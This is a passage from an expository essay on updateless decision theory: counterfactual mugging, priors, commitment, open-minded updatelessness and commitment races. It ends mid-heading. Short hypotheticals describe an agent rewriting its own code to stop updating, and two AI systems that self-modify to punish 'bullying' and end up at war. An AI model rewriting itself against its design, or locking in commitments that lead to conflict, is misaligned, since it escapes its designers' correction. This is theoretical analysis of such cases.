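He calls the first condition Learning-UDT, where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. An agent satisfies it if, for every *n*, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions match those of an updateless agent with prior Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's later behavior must be best according to its original prior as well as every revised one.

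No agent can meet this condition in the weekly mugging. Paying every week is best under P₀, but once the agent has seen tails, refusing every week is best under its revised probabilities. An agent can meet the condition only if the prior and the world contain no permanent cross-branch dependence, or none large enough to matter. A designer who wants Learning-UDT must therefore narrow the prior by leaving out beings like the weekly mugger or limiting their influence, even though they might be real.

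In an imagined dialogue in Demski's essay, an opponent says that this amounts to advising people to be delusional unless reality limits such dependence. Demski concedes, for the sake of argument, that reality doesn't limit it. He compares the restriction to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that no early mistake is fatal. Nobody believes that about the real world, but it is hard to prove that exploring is worthwhile without it. He also suspects that an agent with finite computing power can believe in only finitely many such dependencies at once, which might supply the limit without a special assumption. He lists as an open problem whether anyone can construct a rich prior that satisfies Learning-UDT.

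His other condition, Eventual Learning, changes the decision theory and lets the designer choose as broad a prior as they like. At time *t*, the agent chooses as an updateless agent would if its prior were P*ₖ*, an older set of its beliefs. *k* may lag behind *t*, but it never falls and it grows without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation, though perhaps long after making it.

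With a lag of one year, the agent in the weekly mugging pays 52 times, or $5,200, then updates on the tails result and stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent can keep paying, because the latest toss is never a year old. Demski wants the lag to be long enough to allow this. The definition sets no minimum, so even an agent with no lag satisfies it, though such an agent is fully updateful and never pays.

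With Eventual Learning, the agent gives up any agreement between branches that has to last longer than the lag. Under the original prior and without discounting, an agent that always pays expects 520 × $4,950, or about $2.6 million, from ten years of weekly visits. An agent that stops after a year expects a tenth of that. The designer can think of the difference as the price of insurance against a bad prior. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn in ways that seem bad, but he doesn't claim that rational agents must satisfy it.

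### Would the agent undo its own updating?

The opponent in Demski's dialogue also objects that an agent that will update later behaves in ways its present self would want to prevent. Before the coin is tossed, the agent with a one-year lag can see that it will stop paying after 52 weeks and that this will cost it about $2.3 million in expectation. If it can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to remove the updating, which would leave the designer with an updateless agent after all.

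In the same essay, Demski replies that an updateless agent might also modify itself. A design "tiles" if agents built to it don't want to change it, and in 2024 he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents tile. He expected an agent with a broad prior to probably modify itself out of ignorance. He reasoned that if he could see that updateless agents have trouble learning, a rational agent could see it too. He adds that other branches supply good reasons only if the prior is good.

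Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched such theorems in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They assume that an agent's payoff depends only on its outward behavior, so rewriting itself to perform an act is worth the same as performing it. Under this assumption, an updateless agent that chooses whole policies never strictly prefers to modify itself. For an agent that chooses one act at a time, they also have to assume that it never gets stuck in a poor policy in which each act looks best given the others.

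Demski and colleagues find neither result very satisfying. An agent that picks its whole policy in one calculation isn't really trusting a later self. They call the extra assumption for the agent that chooses act by act "bold and unjustifiable". The theorems do weaken the part of Demski's 2024 answer that relied on there being no such theorems. But they don't help with a bad prior, because they measure expected payoff by the agent's own beliefs. If the designer coded in a mistake about predictors, an agent that tiles has no reason to remove it.

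*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would want to stop updating, but only for future decisions. It has no strong reason to discard what it has already learned. The designer should therefore let the agent learn first, at least until it knows as much as she does. Otherwise "its prior never washes out", and it keeps making sacrifices for the sake of worlds she already knew she was not in. To prevent the agent from stopping its updates too early, the essay suggests making it unable to rewrite itself, or choosing a prior that makes it cautious about doing so.

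This would have saved the agent that faced a fresh coin each week. If it updates through the first 14 tosses and only then becomes updateless, it has a good estimate of the coin's bias and can still make agreements that depend on later tosses. But it refuses deals about anything it has already learned. The essay accepts this too. If its author learned that the coin had landed tails before hearing of Omega's bargain, keeping the money would seem best.

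### Choosing what to depend on

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that an agent can't find a compromise between learning everything and learning nothing by gathering all the information it can and then deciding which parts to use, because the same difficulty arises in that decision. If the agent decides in light of everything it has learned, other parties can exploit the decision as they could any updateful choice, and if it decides without using what it has learned, it is being updateless. An updateless agent thus has to use its prior to decide which observations its acts should depend on, and a bad prior may lead it to decide badly.

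His main example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can insist or give way, and both suffer badly if both insist. A player might plan to watch the other and insist only if the other gives way. An opponent who predicts this plan will insist and win. The plan avoids a collision but lets the opponent decide the result. A player that insists regardless may frighten the opponent into giving way, or may collide with someone who reasoned the same way.

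Suppose winning is worth $1,000, giving way is worth nothing and a collision costs $10,000. Always insisting then has a positive expected value if more than 10 in 11 opponents give way to a player they expect to insist. A designer who believes that 99% would do so expects the policy to gain $890 per meeting. If only 80% do, it loses $1,200 per meeting on average. Even if the agent sees that its opponent has already committed to insisting, it still insists and collides, because its policy doesn't depend on what it sees.

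The agent could learn from earlier collisions if its policy allowed for that. But an opponent who knows the agent will give way after three collisions may find it worthwhile to endure three. The agent therefore also has to use its prior to decide whether its policy should allow such learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch. He didn't recognize updatelessness as refusing to learn or being terrified of information. In his view, information can't spoil the agent's coordination with its other possible selves, so it doesn't need to stay ignorant unless someone else punishes it merely for knowing something. Yudkowsky thinks the punisher would lose by doing so.

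Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated when he described updateless agents as scared of information. His concern is whether an agent should let a future act depend on certain information. Doing so helps in some situations and exposes the agent to exploitation in others, and no rule can tell the two apart for every prior. Agents with different priors will choose differently, and they have to choose before they can find out whether their choice was wise. He had seen no convincing argument that even very intelligent agents would end up with beliefs that let them avoid collisions.

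One commenter suggested a fixed rule: update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent that followed it would stop paying Omega over a digit of π once it had calculated the digit, but would keep paying over the coin. Soto doubts that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information. He also thinks agents with other priors might see an advantage in breaking the rule.

Yudkowsky's reply is correct by the agent's own prior, since being able to respond to information can't lower the expected value of the agent's best policy, which can always ignore that information. But this helps little if the designer's prior is wrong. Her agent can read every record of anti-predictors, believe all of it and describe her mistake accurately, and still take the action that was best under the mistaken prior for an agent that had read those records.

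## May the agent drop its policy on learning that the designer was wrong?

Whether an updateless agent would be justified in dropping its policy depends on what it has learned. "The designer was wrong" can describe several discoveries, one of which does not involve a mistake by the designer.

Counterfactual mugging can show the differences. Omega's coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for $100. The designer gave heads a probability of ½. She fixed that number in the part of the program that ranks policies, with no allowance for error, but left the rest of the program free to learn about coins. (If she had allowed for a biased coin, the policy itself could tell the agent when to stop paying, as it did when Omega made a new toss every week, and there would be nothing to drop.) The agent might now discover any of four things:

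- Bad luck: the coin is fair, and this time it landed tails.
- Carelessness: the coin lands heads once in 200 tosses. The designer had a file of 10,000 earlier tosses showing this, and she never opened it.
- New evidence: the coin has the same bias, but there was no file. It looked like any other coin, and ½ was the sensible estimate. After she deployed the agent, somebody tossed the coin 10,000 times and published the results.
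- A missing possibility: the coin is fair, but No-mega, which pays $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega, is as common as Omega. The designer had never conceived of such a being.

An updateless agent has no reason to drop its policy just because the coin landed tails. The designer expected tails half the time and included the $100 loss when she valued the policy at $4,950. Anyone who still thinks the agent should refuse to pay is objecting to updateless choice rather than to her probabilities.

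The other discoveries show that she valued the policy wrongly. With the biased coin, paying was worth −$49.50 before the toss. With No-mega as common as Omega, paying was worth $2,475 and refusing was worth $5,000. A designer who had known what the agent now knows would have built an agent that refuses. It doesn't follow that this agent may refuse, and philosophers who write about planning disagree over when an agent may abandon a plan.

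### Keeping a plan and reconsidering it

A *sophisticated* chooser first works out what it will want to do later, then picks the best plan it expects to carry out. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Going and not drinking would be best, but she doesn't expect to manage it, so she should stay home. Similarly, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay Omega on tails, so it never plans to pay.

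Such an agent could still arrange payment in advance, perhaps by leaving $100 with someone who will hand it over on tails. Meacham calls this binding, which means having an extra option now that settles what happens later. Without that option, a sophisticated agent refuses to pay after each of the four discoveries. It would have refused even if the coin had been fair, so the designer's carelessness and the new evidence make no difference to its choice.

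Edward McClennen's *resolute* chooser, from his 1990 book on dynamic choice, relies on willpower rather than extra options. It adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently without one. A resolute agent that had planned to pay therefore pays on tails. Resoluteness is easiest to defend when the agent planned for what happened, and it did plan for tails. It didn't plan for a biased coin, so it could reconsider on finding the file or the new results without being weak-willed. But resoluteness alone doesn't determine which surprises are serious enough to justify reconsidering.

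In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to work out when an agent should keep a commitment, using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle as one example. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes she sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserable for a day, and the scholar is very good at reading intentions. By morning the money is either there or not, so drinking can only make her ill. Kavka thinks it would be irrational to drink, but Gauthier thinks she should, because a person who reasons as he recommends can form the intention and get the money. He judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on the agent's life, including the opportunities it opens up.

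Gauthier had earlier defended a rule that fits the designer's situation quite well. Under this rule, an agent reviews the reasoning behind its commitment and carries the commitment out if that reasoning was sound given what it knew then. It may stop if circumstances are very different from those it envisaged, or if it comes to believe that it lacked good reason to commit at the time.

If we treat the designer's reasoning as the agent's own, this rule requires the agent to pay after bad luck but allows it to stop if it finds the unopened file. New evidence about the coin is harder to classify. The designer's estimate of ½ was reasonable when she made it, which suggests that the agent should keep paying. But a biased coin might also count as a circumstance she hadn't envisaged.

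By 1994 Gauthier had rejected the rule because of failed threats. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbor helps, and the neighbor stops helping anyway. The threat may have been a good gamble, but the farmer now knows it failed, and he would lose the use of the lane if he carried it out. On Gauthier's new position, as Macintosh (2022) summarizes it, acting on an intention is never rational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it.

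A farmer who offers to return a neighbor's help has to do so only if the neighbor has helped, but a farmer who makes a threat has to carry it out only if the threat has failed. Omega's request is like the failed threat because it comes only when the agent has lost the bet. If the agent committed itself to this one deal, paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had made no commitment. On Gauthier's 1994 view it should therefore refuse, which means that bad luck alone releases it from the commitment.

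Gauthier accepts some commitments that lead to a loss, provided they belong to a general policy that benefits the agent. A firm may take a loss to retaliate against price-cutting if it still does better than it would have done with no policy of retaliating. Likewise, an agent that expects many offers from Omega on fair coins can pay when it loses. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would do the agent more harm if they failed than the whole policy could do it good. By the same reasoning, an agent that could see MacAskill's bomb in the left-hand box would be free to take the other box. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can make an agent's choices look best from every point in time.

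If the coin is biased, a policy of paying will usually leave the agent worse off than having no policy, so it may stop. The agent makes this comparison with what it knows now, so it doesn't matter whether the designer was careless or lacked the evidence. Oddly, the result also depends on past winnings. Suppose the agent once won $10,000 from the biased coin and has since paid fifty times. It is still $5,000 ahead of an agent with no policy, so on this test it may have to keep paying. In a footnote, Gauthier accepts that people can reasonably change their minds when they find that a situation was not what they took it to be. That could let this agent stop, but he left the details for another occasion.

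Gauthier and McClennen both rely on a commitment that the agent made earlier, but Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* doesn't need one. It requires agents to do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to, given the credences (probabilities) and utilities they started with. This is very close to updateless choice. Some have objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes. He thinks we should accept a decision rule to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

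The theory's implications for the biased coin depend on what "initial credences" means. If they are the first probabilities the agent had, our agent must keep using ½ and pays no matter what it learns. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because giving those probabilities so much authority seems arbitrary. He finds it more attractive to use "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. He also mentions using the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

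An agent with ur-priors gets a different answer, because someone with no evidence ought to allow that a coin might be biased. The best policy from that starting point is to pay if the coin's record looks ordinary and refuse if it shows one head in 200 tosses. The agent therefore refuses when it sees such a lopsided record, whether in the designer's old file or in new results, but still pays when it has merely had bad luck. This assumes that the record would also have been available if the coin had landed heads, so that Omega's forecast takes account of it.

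Meacham also has a version for agents that are unsure what their initial credences were. The agent calculates a policy's value under each set of credences it might have had, then averages the results, weighted by how likely it now thinks each set is. If it is 98% sure that the right initial credence for heads was 1/200 and gives a 2% chance to ½, the policy of paying is worth 0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $49.50, or about $50, so the agent still pays. It stops paying only if it is slightly more than 99% sure that the right credence was 1/200.

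### Does the designer's prior bind the agent?

Gauthier's farmer can at least be held to a promise he made, whereas the agent never agreed to its prior, which was in place before the agent could agree to anything.

Many Bayesians argue that people's probabilities should fit together over time, because otherwise they can expect bad consequences. David Christensen pointed out that groups whose members disagree face bad consequences too. Suppose the designer and the agent share a bank account. She thinks the chance that a coin lands heads is ½, and the agent thinks it is 1/200. A bookmaker can pay the agent $1 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, and sell the designer an identical ticket for $49. Each thinks it has a good deal, but together they lose $48 however the coin lands.

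But people aren't generally irrational for disagreeing with each other. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general rational pressure to agree with one's earlier self either, though particular cases can create it. A shared bank account might be such a case. It would give the designer and the agent a reason to agree, but not a reason to agree on her number, since both using 1/200 would protect them from the bookmaker just as well.

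The agent never promised itself that it would keep to its prior. Even if it had, it could release itself whenever it liked, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the one who made it.

The agent's policy is more like an instruction from someone else. The designer may be entitled to decide what her machine does with her money, but that doesn't make her right about the coin. If she told an assistant to pay because she thought the coin was fair, a sensible assistant who learned otherwise would check with her. But by fixing the probability at ½ in the code, she has in effect told the machine to pay no matter what it learns, even if she only wanted it to pay when the coin is fair.

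If the machine checks with the designer after the coin lands tails, she also knows that she has lost, and she may want to keep her $100. Omega can predict that call and her answer. Before the toss, she would have wanted the machine to pay if the coin was fair and refuse if it was biased, but afterward she might want it to refuse in either case. A machine that follows her latest wishes is only as updateless as she is, so "what the designer would want" has to mean what she would have wanted at a particular time, given particular information.

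The prior might also be a disposition that the agent can't change. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that binding effectively turns one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan. He thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing this way but can't rationally decide to one-box. Gauthier imagines the same kind of arrangement for the toxin. Just before midnight, somebody ties the woman to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin at eight. She has no choice to make in the morning, so she isn't keeping a commitment. If the designer has wired in the prior so firmly that nothing the agent learns can affect its ranking of policies, the useful question is whether the designer should have given it a way to stop paying, since there is no point in asking whether it *may* stop.

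Schwarz also doubts that people should bind themselves to one-box before they know what problems they will face, because they might meet the inverse predictor instead. Whether binding is worthwhile depends on how common each predictor is, and the designer may have been wrong about that.

What the agent can do, what the designer would want and what rationality requires can therefore differ. Suppose the agent finds the unopened file. If the designer had read it before the toss, she would have wanted the agent to refuse, but the agent may be unable to. Sophisticated choice and the literal reading of Meacham's theory imply opposite answers about whether paying would be irrational.

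### If the designer knows that she may be wrong

Demski argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that a designer can want her agent to abandon a mistaken prior. In his imagined dialogue, people want to give a machine the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to find out which is right. One candidate is so bad that even an updateless machine that gave each a 50% weight would cause a catastrophe, as judged by the other candidate. Demski's opponent agrees that the machine should learn which candidate is right and use that one. Demski replies that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior is correct.

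A numerical example shows when the argument works. Suppose candidate A assigns a 50% probability to there being lizards who will pay $1 million to any machine that would refuse Omega whatever it had learned. Under candidate B, the lizards have zero probability and the machine will meet Omega. The machine then learns that B is right. Under B, paying is worth $4,950. But if the machine still gives each candidate half the weight, it values paying at ½ × $4,950 = $2,475 and refusing at ½ × ½ × $1,000,000 = $250,000, so it refuses Omega.

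If A and B are two theories about the world, and the designer really thought them equally likely, this is the policy she should have wanted. By her own probabilities, the ability to learn would have gained her $2,475 and lost her $250,000. Demski's argument would then be little more than a request to stop being updateless.

The argument is much stronger if she is unsure which prior expresses her own beliefs. In that case, she should find out which one does rather than compromise between them. If she gives the lizards no chance, A misdescribes her beliefs, and she has no reason to sacrifice anything for it.

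Demski thinks "uncertainty about our own beliefs" is a subtly wrong description, and that people are really unsure which beliefs they *endorse*. This makes the argument more useful for the biased coin, because the designer did believe the coin was fair and so wasn't mistaken about her own beliefs. But she presumably also endorsed estimating a coin's bias from its record. If so, she meant ½ as an estimate, and an agent that replaces it after reading the unopened file or the new results is carrying out her design. She had no similar reason to want the agent to treat one losing toss as a correction.

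The opponent in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* also objects that if an agent expects its later beliefs to be better, its prior already gives it a reason to use them, so it doesn't need a separate way of changing the prior. Demski agrees that one can trust beliefs without knowing what they are. For example, Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more of the relevant information. But to plan for every belief it might later have, the agent would have to fit all of them inside its starting prior, and its later beliefs may be at least as large and complicated as that prior. A designer has the same difficulty, since it is far easier for her to tell the machine to estimate a coin's bias from the best records available than to list every record it might find.

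The designer shouldn't trust the machine's later beliefs unconditionally, though. Meacham describes someone who knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet. She would rather follow a fixed rule of betting on heads than rely on what she will believe at the time. Similarly, if the designer expects someone to tamper with the coin's records, she may prefer the machine to keep using ½.

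### What a predictor can rely on

The main objection to such a release is that it may destroy the commitment. One reader of Demski's essay argued that an agent that changes its prior after noticing it is in a bad world is not updateless, and gives up the strategic gains. On tails, the agent knows heads didn't happen, so it can always claim that the designer was wrong to give heads a probability of ½. If that claim releases the agent, Omega will predict that it will refuse to pay, and will give it nothing on heads. The policy's expected value then falls from $4,950 to zero, even though the coin is fair and the designer made no error.

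A limited right to reconsider doesn't always have to have this effect. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer wants a neighbor's help with his harvest and offers to help with hers in return. There is an 80% chance that the exchange will be worth 8 to him and a 20% chance that it will be worth nothing. Harvesting alone is worth 5, so the exchange, worth 6.4 on average, is a good gamble. But if he will return her help only when things turn out well for him, she can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping. She gets 9 by not helping, so she declines.

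Gauthier concludes that only an unconditional assurance would persuade her, which is true if the alternative is to excuse the farmer whenever he loses. But by the same figures, she only needs him to return her help more than 90% of the time. If he could back out in one case in 20, she would still expect 9.5 and would agree.

For the agent facing Omega, the cost of a release depends on how often it finds mistakes that aren't there. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the coin is biased and lands heads once in 200 tosses, and that otherwise it is fair. She can add a clause that lets the agent refuse if it finds a bias. The clause always works when the coin is biased, but sometimes it also releases the agent when the coin is fair, and Omega predicts this. (The figures are simple arithmetic on Omega's payoffs, with the reward kept at $10,000.)

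| Omega's request | Average gain from paying, fair coin | Average loss from paying, biased coin | Highest rate of false alarms at which the clause is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,950 | $49.50 | 0.11% |
| $1,000 | $4,500 | $945 | 2.3% |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | $4,925 | 22% |

If Omega asks for $100, as in Nesov's original problem, the designer should leave out the clause if it would misfire for more than about one fair coin in 900, because occasionally paying for a biased coin costs less than losing Omega's trust. If Omega asks for $5,000, the clause is worth having even if it misfires for a fifth of fair coins.

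To keep false alarms rare, the test for a mistake has to ignore the agent's loss. The agent can ask whether it would have found the same evidence if the coin had landed heads. The unopened file meets this condition, and so do the new results if somebody would have published them either way, but the losing toss does not. If Omega shows the agent a damaging record only after tails, the agent has to consider that Omega may have selected it. Eventual Learning has no such condition, so it eventually releases the agent from its policy even when the agent has learned only that it was unlucky.

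The test also needs a standard for what the prior should have been. In a footnote to *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski says he regards a toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a sequence that seems to approach 50% heads and has no other pattern he can exploit. The agent could apply this standard to all the recorded tosses except the one it is being asked to pay for.

The standard also has to apply when it costs the agent money. If the designer had entered 1/200 for a coin whose record shows it is fair, the same test should make the agent start paying on tails. An agent that looks for mistakes only when finding one would save it $100 will conclude far too often that the designer was wrong.

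Finally, the designer has to fix the test in advance and make it definite enough for a predictor to work out the result. She might release the agent if the last ten recorded tosses before Omega's were all tails. A fair coin lands tails ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024, and a coin that lands heads once in 200 tosses does so about 95% of the time. Even with a $100 request and a 10% chance of bias, this rule is just accurate enough to be worth having.

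The rule applies whether or not the designer should have known about the bias. That matters when we judge her work, but if carelessness were the only ground for release, an agent whose designer had a good excuse would have to keep paying on a coin that everyone now knows is biased.

A missing possibility is much harder to test for. The designer can choose a threshold for coins because she knows what a biased coin is, but she can't set one for No-mega if she has never thought of it. She could instead let the agent choose its policy again whenever it learns of a new kind of predictor, but other parties might then tell it about new predictors just to change what it does.

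## What does an agent risk by staying open to revision?

Other parties may manipulate an agent that reconsiders its policy, but an agent that never reconsiders can't correct for what its designer failed to think of. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare these dangers, using a game in which an opponent can make an agent revise its prior just by making a move.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

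Their proposal deals with awareness growth, in which an agent conceives of a possibility that was missing from its prior. For example, a player might discover a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the agent needs a new prior that covers more possibilities.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. It never goes back on an earlier decision, but that decision may have been terrible if the prior left out something important. The plan may also be impossible to carry out. If the newly discovered rule forbids the planned move, the agent has no guidance on what to do instead. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could then follow the nearest plan that is still possible, or be open-minded just that once.

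An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows whichever policy looks best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. For example, a driver who has thrown away her steering wheel can no longer choose a policy of swerving. Macé and colleagues call this version "ex-ante optimal" because the agent still judges policies from the starting point.

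The agent therefore doesn't become updateful. Suppose it hears about No-mega after Omega's coin has landed tails. It gives No-mega the weight it now thinks No-mega should have had all along, and may refuse to pay as a result. But it still gives heads a probability of ½, because it was aware from the start that the coin could land either way.

Macé and colleagues also define an *unexploitable* open-minded agent, which revises in the same way unless the revision would let an opponent exploit it. In that case, it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

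### The pressure to commit early

An agent may not want to wait until it has thought of every relevant possibility before it commits to anything, even if its designer hopes to avoid the problem that way. *The Commitment Races problem* explains why. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel beats an opponent who cares only about consequences, since he can now only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to commit first. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so agents also have a reason to become updateless early.

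"First" here depends on what each agent knows about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that works out that its opponent is committed to daring will want to swerve, so it may prefer to commit before working that out. Soto adds that even thinking about the incentives in a game can reveal something about what the other player will do. An agent that fears such discoveries might commit after a few seconds' thought.

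In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard for dividing gains. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. Neither had considered that an opponent might have a slightly different idea of fairness, and Macé and colleagues expect a hurried agent to miss possibilities like this.

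The essay's author is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but has felt the temptation personally. On first learning about updatelessness, the author resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

### Chicken with a predictor

In Macé and colleagues' version of the game, Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. He dares or swerves, she sees what he did, and then she dares or swerves. Before moving, he predicts perfectly how she would respond to each of his moves, and he picks the move that is best for him. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they both dare. (Both swerving is never her best outcome and plays no part in what follows.)

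Alice is better off swerving once the predictor has dared, so he will dare if he expects her to swerve. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he predicts this and swerves, and she loses nothing. Refusing to pay the blackmailer worked for the same reason.

Suppose that some opponents dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", but they needn't be irrational. Such an opponent might enjoy crashes, might have committed himself to daring on some principle of fairness, or might be a predictor who wrongly expected Alice to swerve. Alice's policy has no effect on what a crazy opponent does, so for her, meeting one is like finding a pair of boxes that no predictor has touched.

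If the prior gives the crazy type a probability of *p*, Alice's two serious options are worth

always daring: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

swerving when dared: −1.

The second policy loses 1 against every predictor, because normal predictors exploit it and crazy ones dare anyway. It is better when *p* is above 1/10.

An updateful Alice would swerve after any dare, whatever *p* was. An updateless Alice with *p* at 1/20 always dares, for an average loss of 0.5. She crashes into any opponent who dares, even though she can be sure by then that he is crazy, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved.

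### When Alice hasn't thought of the crazy type

Suppose next that Alice starts out aware only of normal predictors. Always daring seems to cost nothing, so she adopts that policy. Then her opponent dares. She had thought this couldn't happen, and it now occurs to her that he may be crazy. (She might instead suspect that her eyes have deceived her, but Macé and colleagues set that aside.)

A closed-minded Alice dares as planned, while an open-minded Alice has to decide what probability *p* she should have given the crazy type. In a deliberately unrealistic illustration, Macé and colleagues have her divide the probability equally among the types she can think of, which makes *p* ½. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she had chosen a *p* below 1/10, she would have dared too.

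Swerving saves Alice 9 if the opponent is crazy. But a normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve. So he dares, although he would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. He only has to act as a crazy opponent would, without telling her anything false or even claiming to be crazy.

The table shows what Alice gets in each case. The last column uses the real share of crazy opponents, *c*, which may differ from both of her priors.

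| Alice's type | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −10*c* |
| Open-minded, revised *p* above 1/10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, revised *p* below 1/10 | 0 | −10 | −10*c* |

If a quarter of opponents are crazy, the closed-minded Alice loses 2.5 per game on average, and an open-minded Alice who settled on ½ loses 1. If only one in 100 is crazy, the closed-minded Alice loses 0.1 and the open-minded one still loses 1. In that case, the open-minded Alice has corrected her original mistake of giving the crazy type no weight, but has made a worse one by giving it far too much.

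### Optimal or unexploitable?

Macé and colleagues say that an opponent exploits awareness growth when his own best move makes the agent aware of something new and the policy the agent then thinks best does worse against him than its old policy would have. Both conditions hold in Chicken, where a normal predictor does best by daring and Alice's new policy gets −1 against him instead of 0.

The unexploitable agent avoids this by refusing to revise, so it always dares. By its own revised prior of ½, it expects to lose 5 when it could lose 1. The agent will actually face this conflict, because every crazy opponent it meets will make it aware that crazy opponents exist.

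No rule for choosing policies can therefore guarantee both properties in every problem. They conflict when an opponent can point out a fact that makes the agent change its policy, and the change hurts the agent against that opponent but is still best on average over all the opponents it might have faced. They don't conflict if Alice's revised *p* is below 1/10, because always daring is then the best policy and no normal predictor can gain by surprising her.

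Macé and colleagues prefer optimality because they think the unexploitable version "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation", and that an agent who accepts its revised prior should also accept what follows from it. The −1 that Alice expects from swerving already includes her losses to predictors who take advantage of her. To avoid that loss of 1, the unexploitable agent risks losing 10 in cases it now considers just as likely. This argument, like the original one for updatelessness, depends on how good the prior is.

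### Does a revocable commitment give up value?

One reader of the proposal objected that, in the usual version of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice can back out, her opponent can commit in the meantime, and she then has to swerve, whereas a firmer commitment would have made him swerve. In this reader's view, Alice should use her current probabilities to decide whether to commit. If she knows her model is imperfect, she can make those probabilities more cautious, but she can't use information she doesn't have yet.

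One author replied that Alice loses nothing in expectation according to the prior she now thinks she should have had. She does lose something to opponents who exploit her, but she knew when she first committed herself that she hadn't thought of everything, and she is now deferring to a version of herself that has thought of more. The author agreed that Alice should reserve some probability for "none of the above", and that this might keep her from making some bad commitments. But once she has thought of a specific possibility, she still has to choose whether to judge her policy by the old prior or the new one.

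The reader and the author were counting different things. The reader was right that Alice gives up 1 to each normal predictor, while the author was averaging over normal and crazy opponents at probabilities that Alice endorses. Near the end of the exchange, the reader complained that the argument left out the *actual* mix of opponents, and the answer for a designer depends on that mix. If Alice's revised *p* is above 1/10, being able to revoke the commitment helps her when more than a tenth of her opponents really are crazy, and otherwise it doesn't.

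*The Commitment Races problem* raises the worry that open-mindedness merely changes what agents race to do. If agents revise their priors when they meet behavior they hadn't imagined, each can gain by committing to something outlandish. The others learn of the commitment, revise their priors, and conclude that they should have been the kind of agent that gives in. A blackmailer could use this on an agent that had never thought of his particular threat.

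The author replied that it isn't clear why this sort of exploitation is objectionable. If Alice had been aware of crazy opponents all along and had given them enough weight, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Discovering them late leaves her no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start. The critic answered that one could say much the same for anyone who gives in to threats, since a person who knew a threat was coming would also have wanted to give in. The author then distinguished being certain of a threat from giving threats some weight in advance, and said the argument needs only the second.

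One of the authors also argued that open-mindedness only rewards other parties for telling an agent things that it would have wanted to know from the start. But those parties can choose which of these things to mention. Suppose the agent would have wanted to know about both No-mega and its opposite, and the two cancel out. If it is told about both, it goes on paying Omega. If it is told only about No-mega, it may stop, and end up worse off than if it had been told about neither.

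### Can an agent reconstruct its prior?

The same critic found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy". To work out what it should have believed at the start, an agent has to remove everything it has learned from observation while keeping everything it knows by reasoning. The critic doubts that the two separate cleanly. In Alice's case, her opponent's dare makes her think of crazy opponents, but it is also very strong evidence that she has met one, since her policy was always to dare. Her reconstructed prior has to include the possibility of crazy opponents without using that evidence.

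Even if an agent could ignore empirical evidence, it would build up its hypotheses gradually as it reasoned. It could still gain by committing itself before its reasoning turned up something inconvenient. The critic concludes that ignoring empirical evidence solves only part of the commitment race problem.

One author tried to make the objection precise with an example. Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging on a mathematical statement instead of a coin toss, and the agent first becomes aware of the statement when it learns a proof of it. The agent should then act on the probability it would have given the statement before seeing the proof, but nobody knows how to assign such probabilities. The author agreed that this is a problem but pointed out that it affects every decision theory that uses probabilities for mathematical facts. That is fair, but an open-minded agent will meet the problem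 more often than a closed-minded one, because it has to work out what it should have believed every time its awareness grows.

### Why there is no agreed rule for the new probabilities

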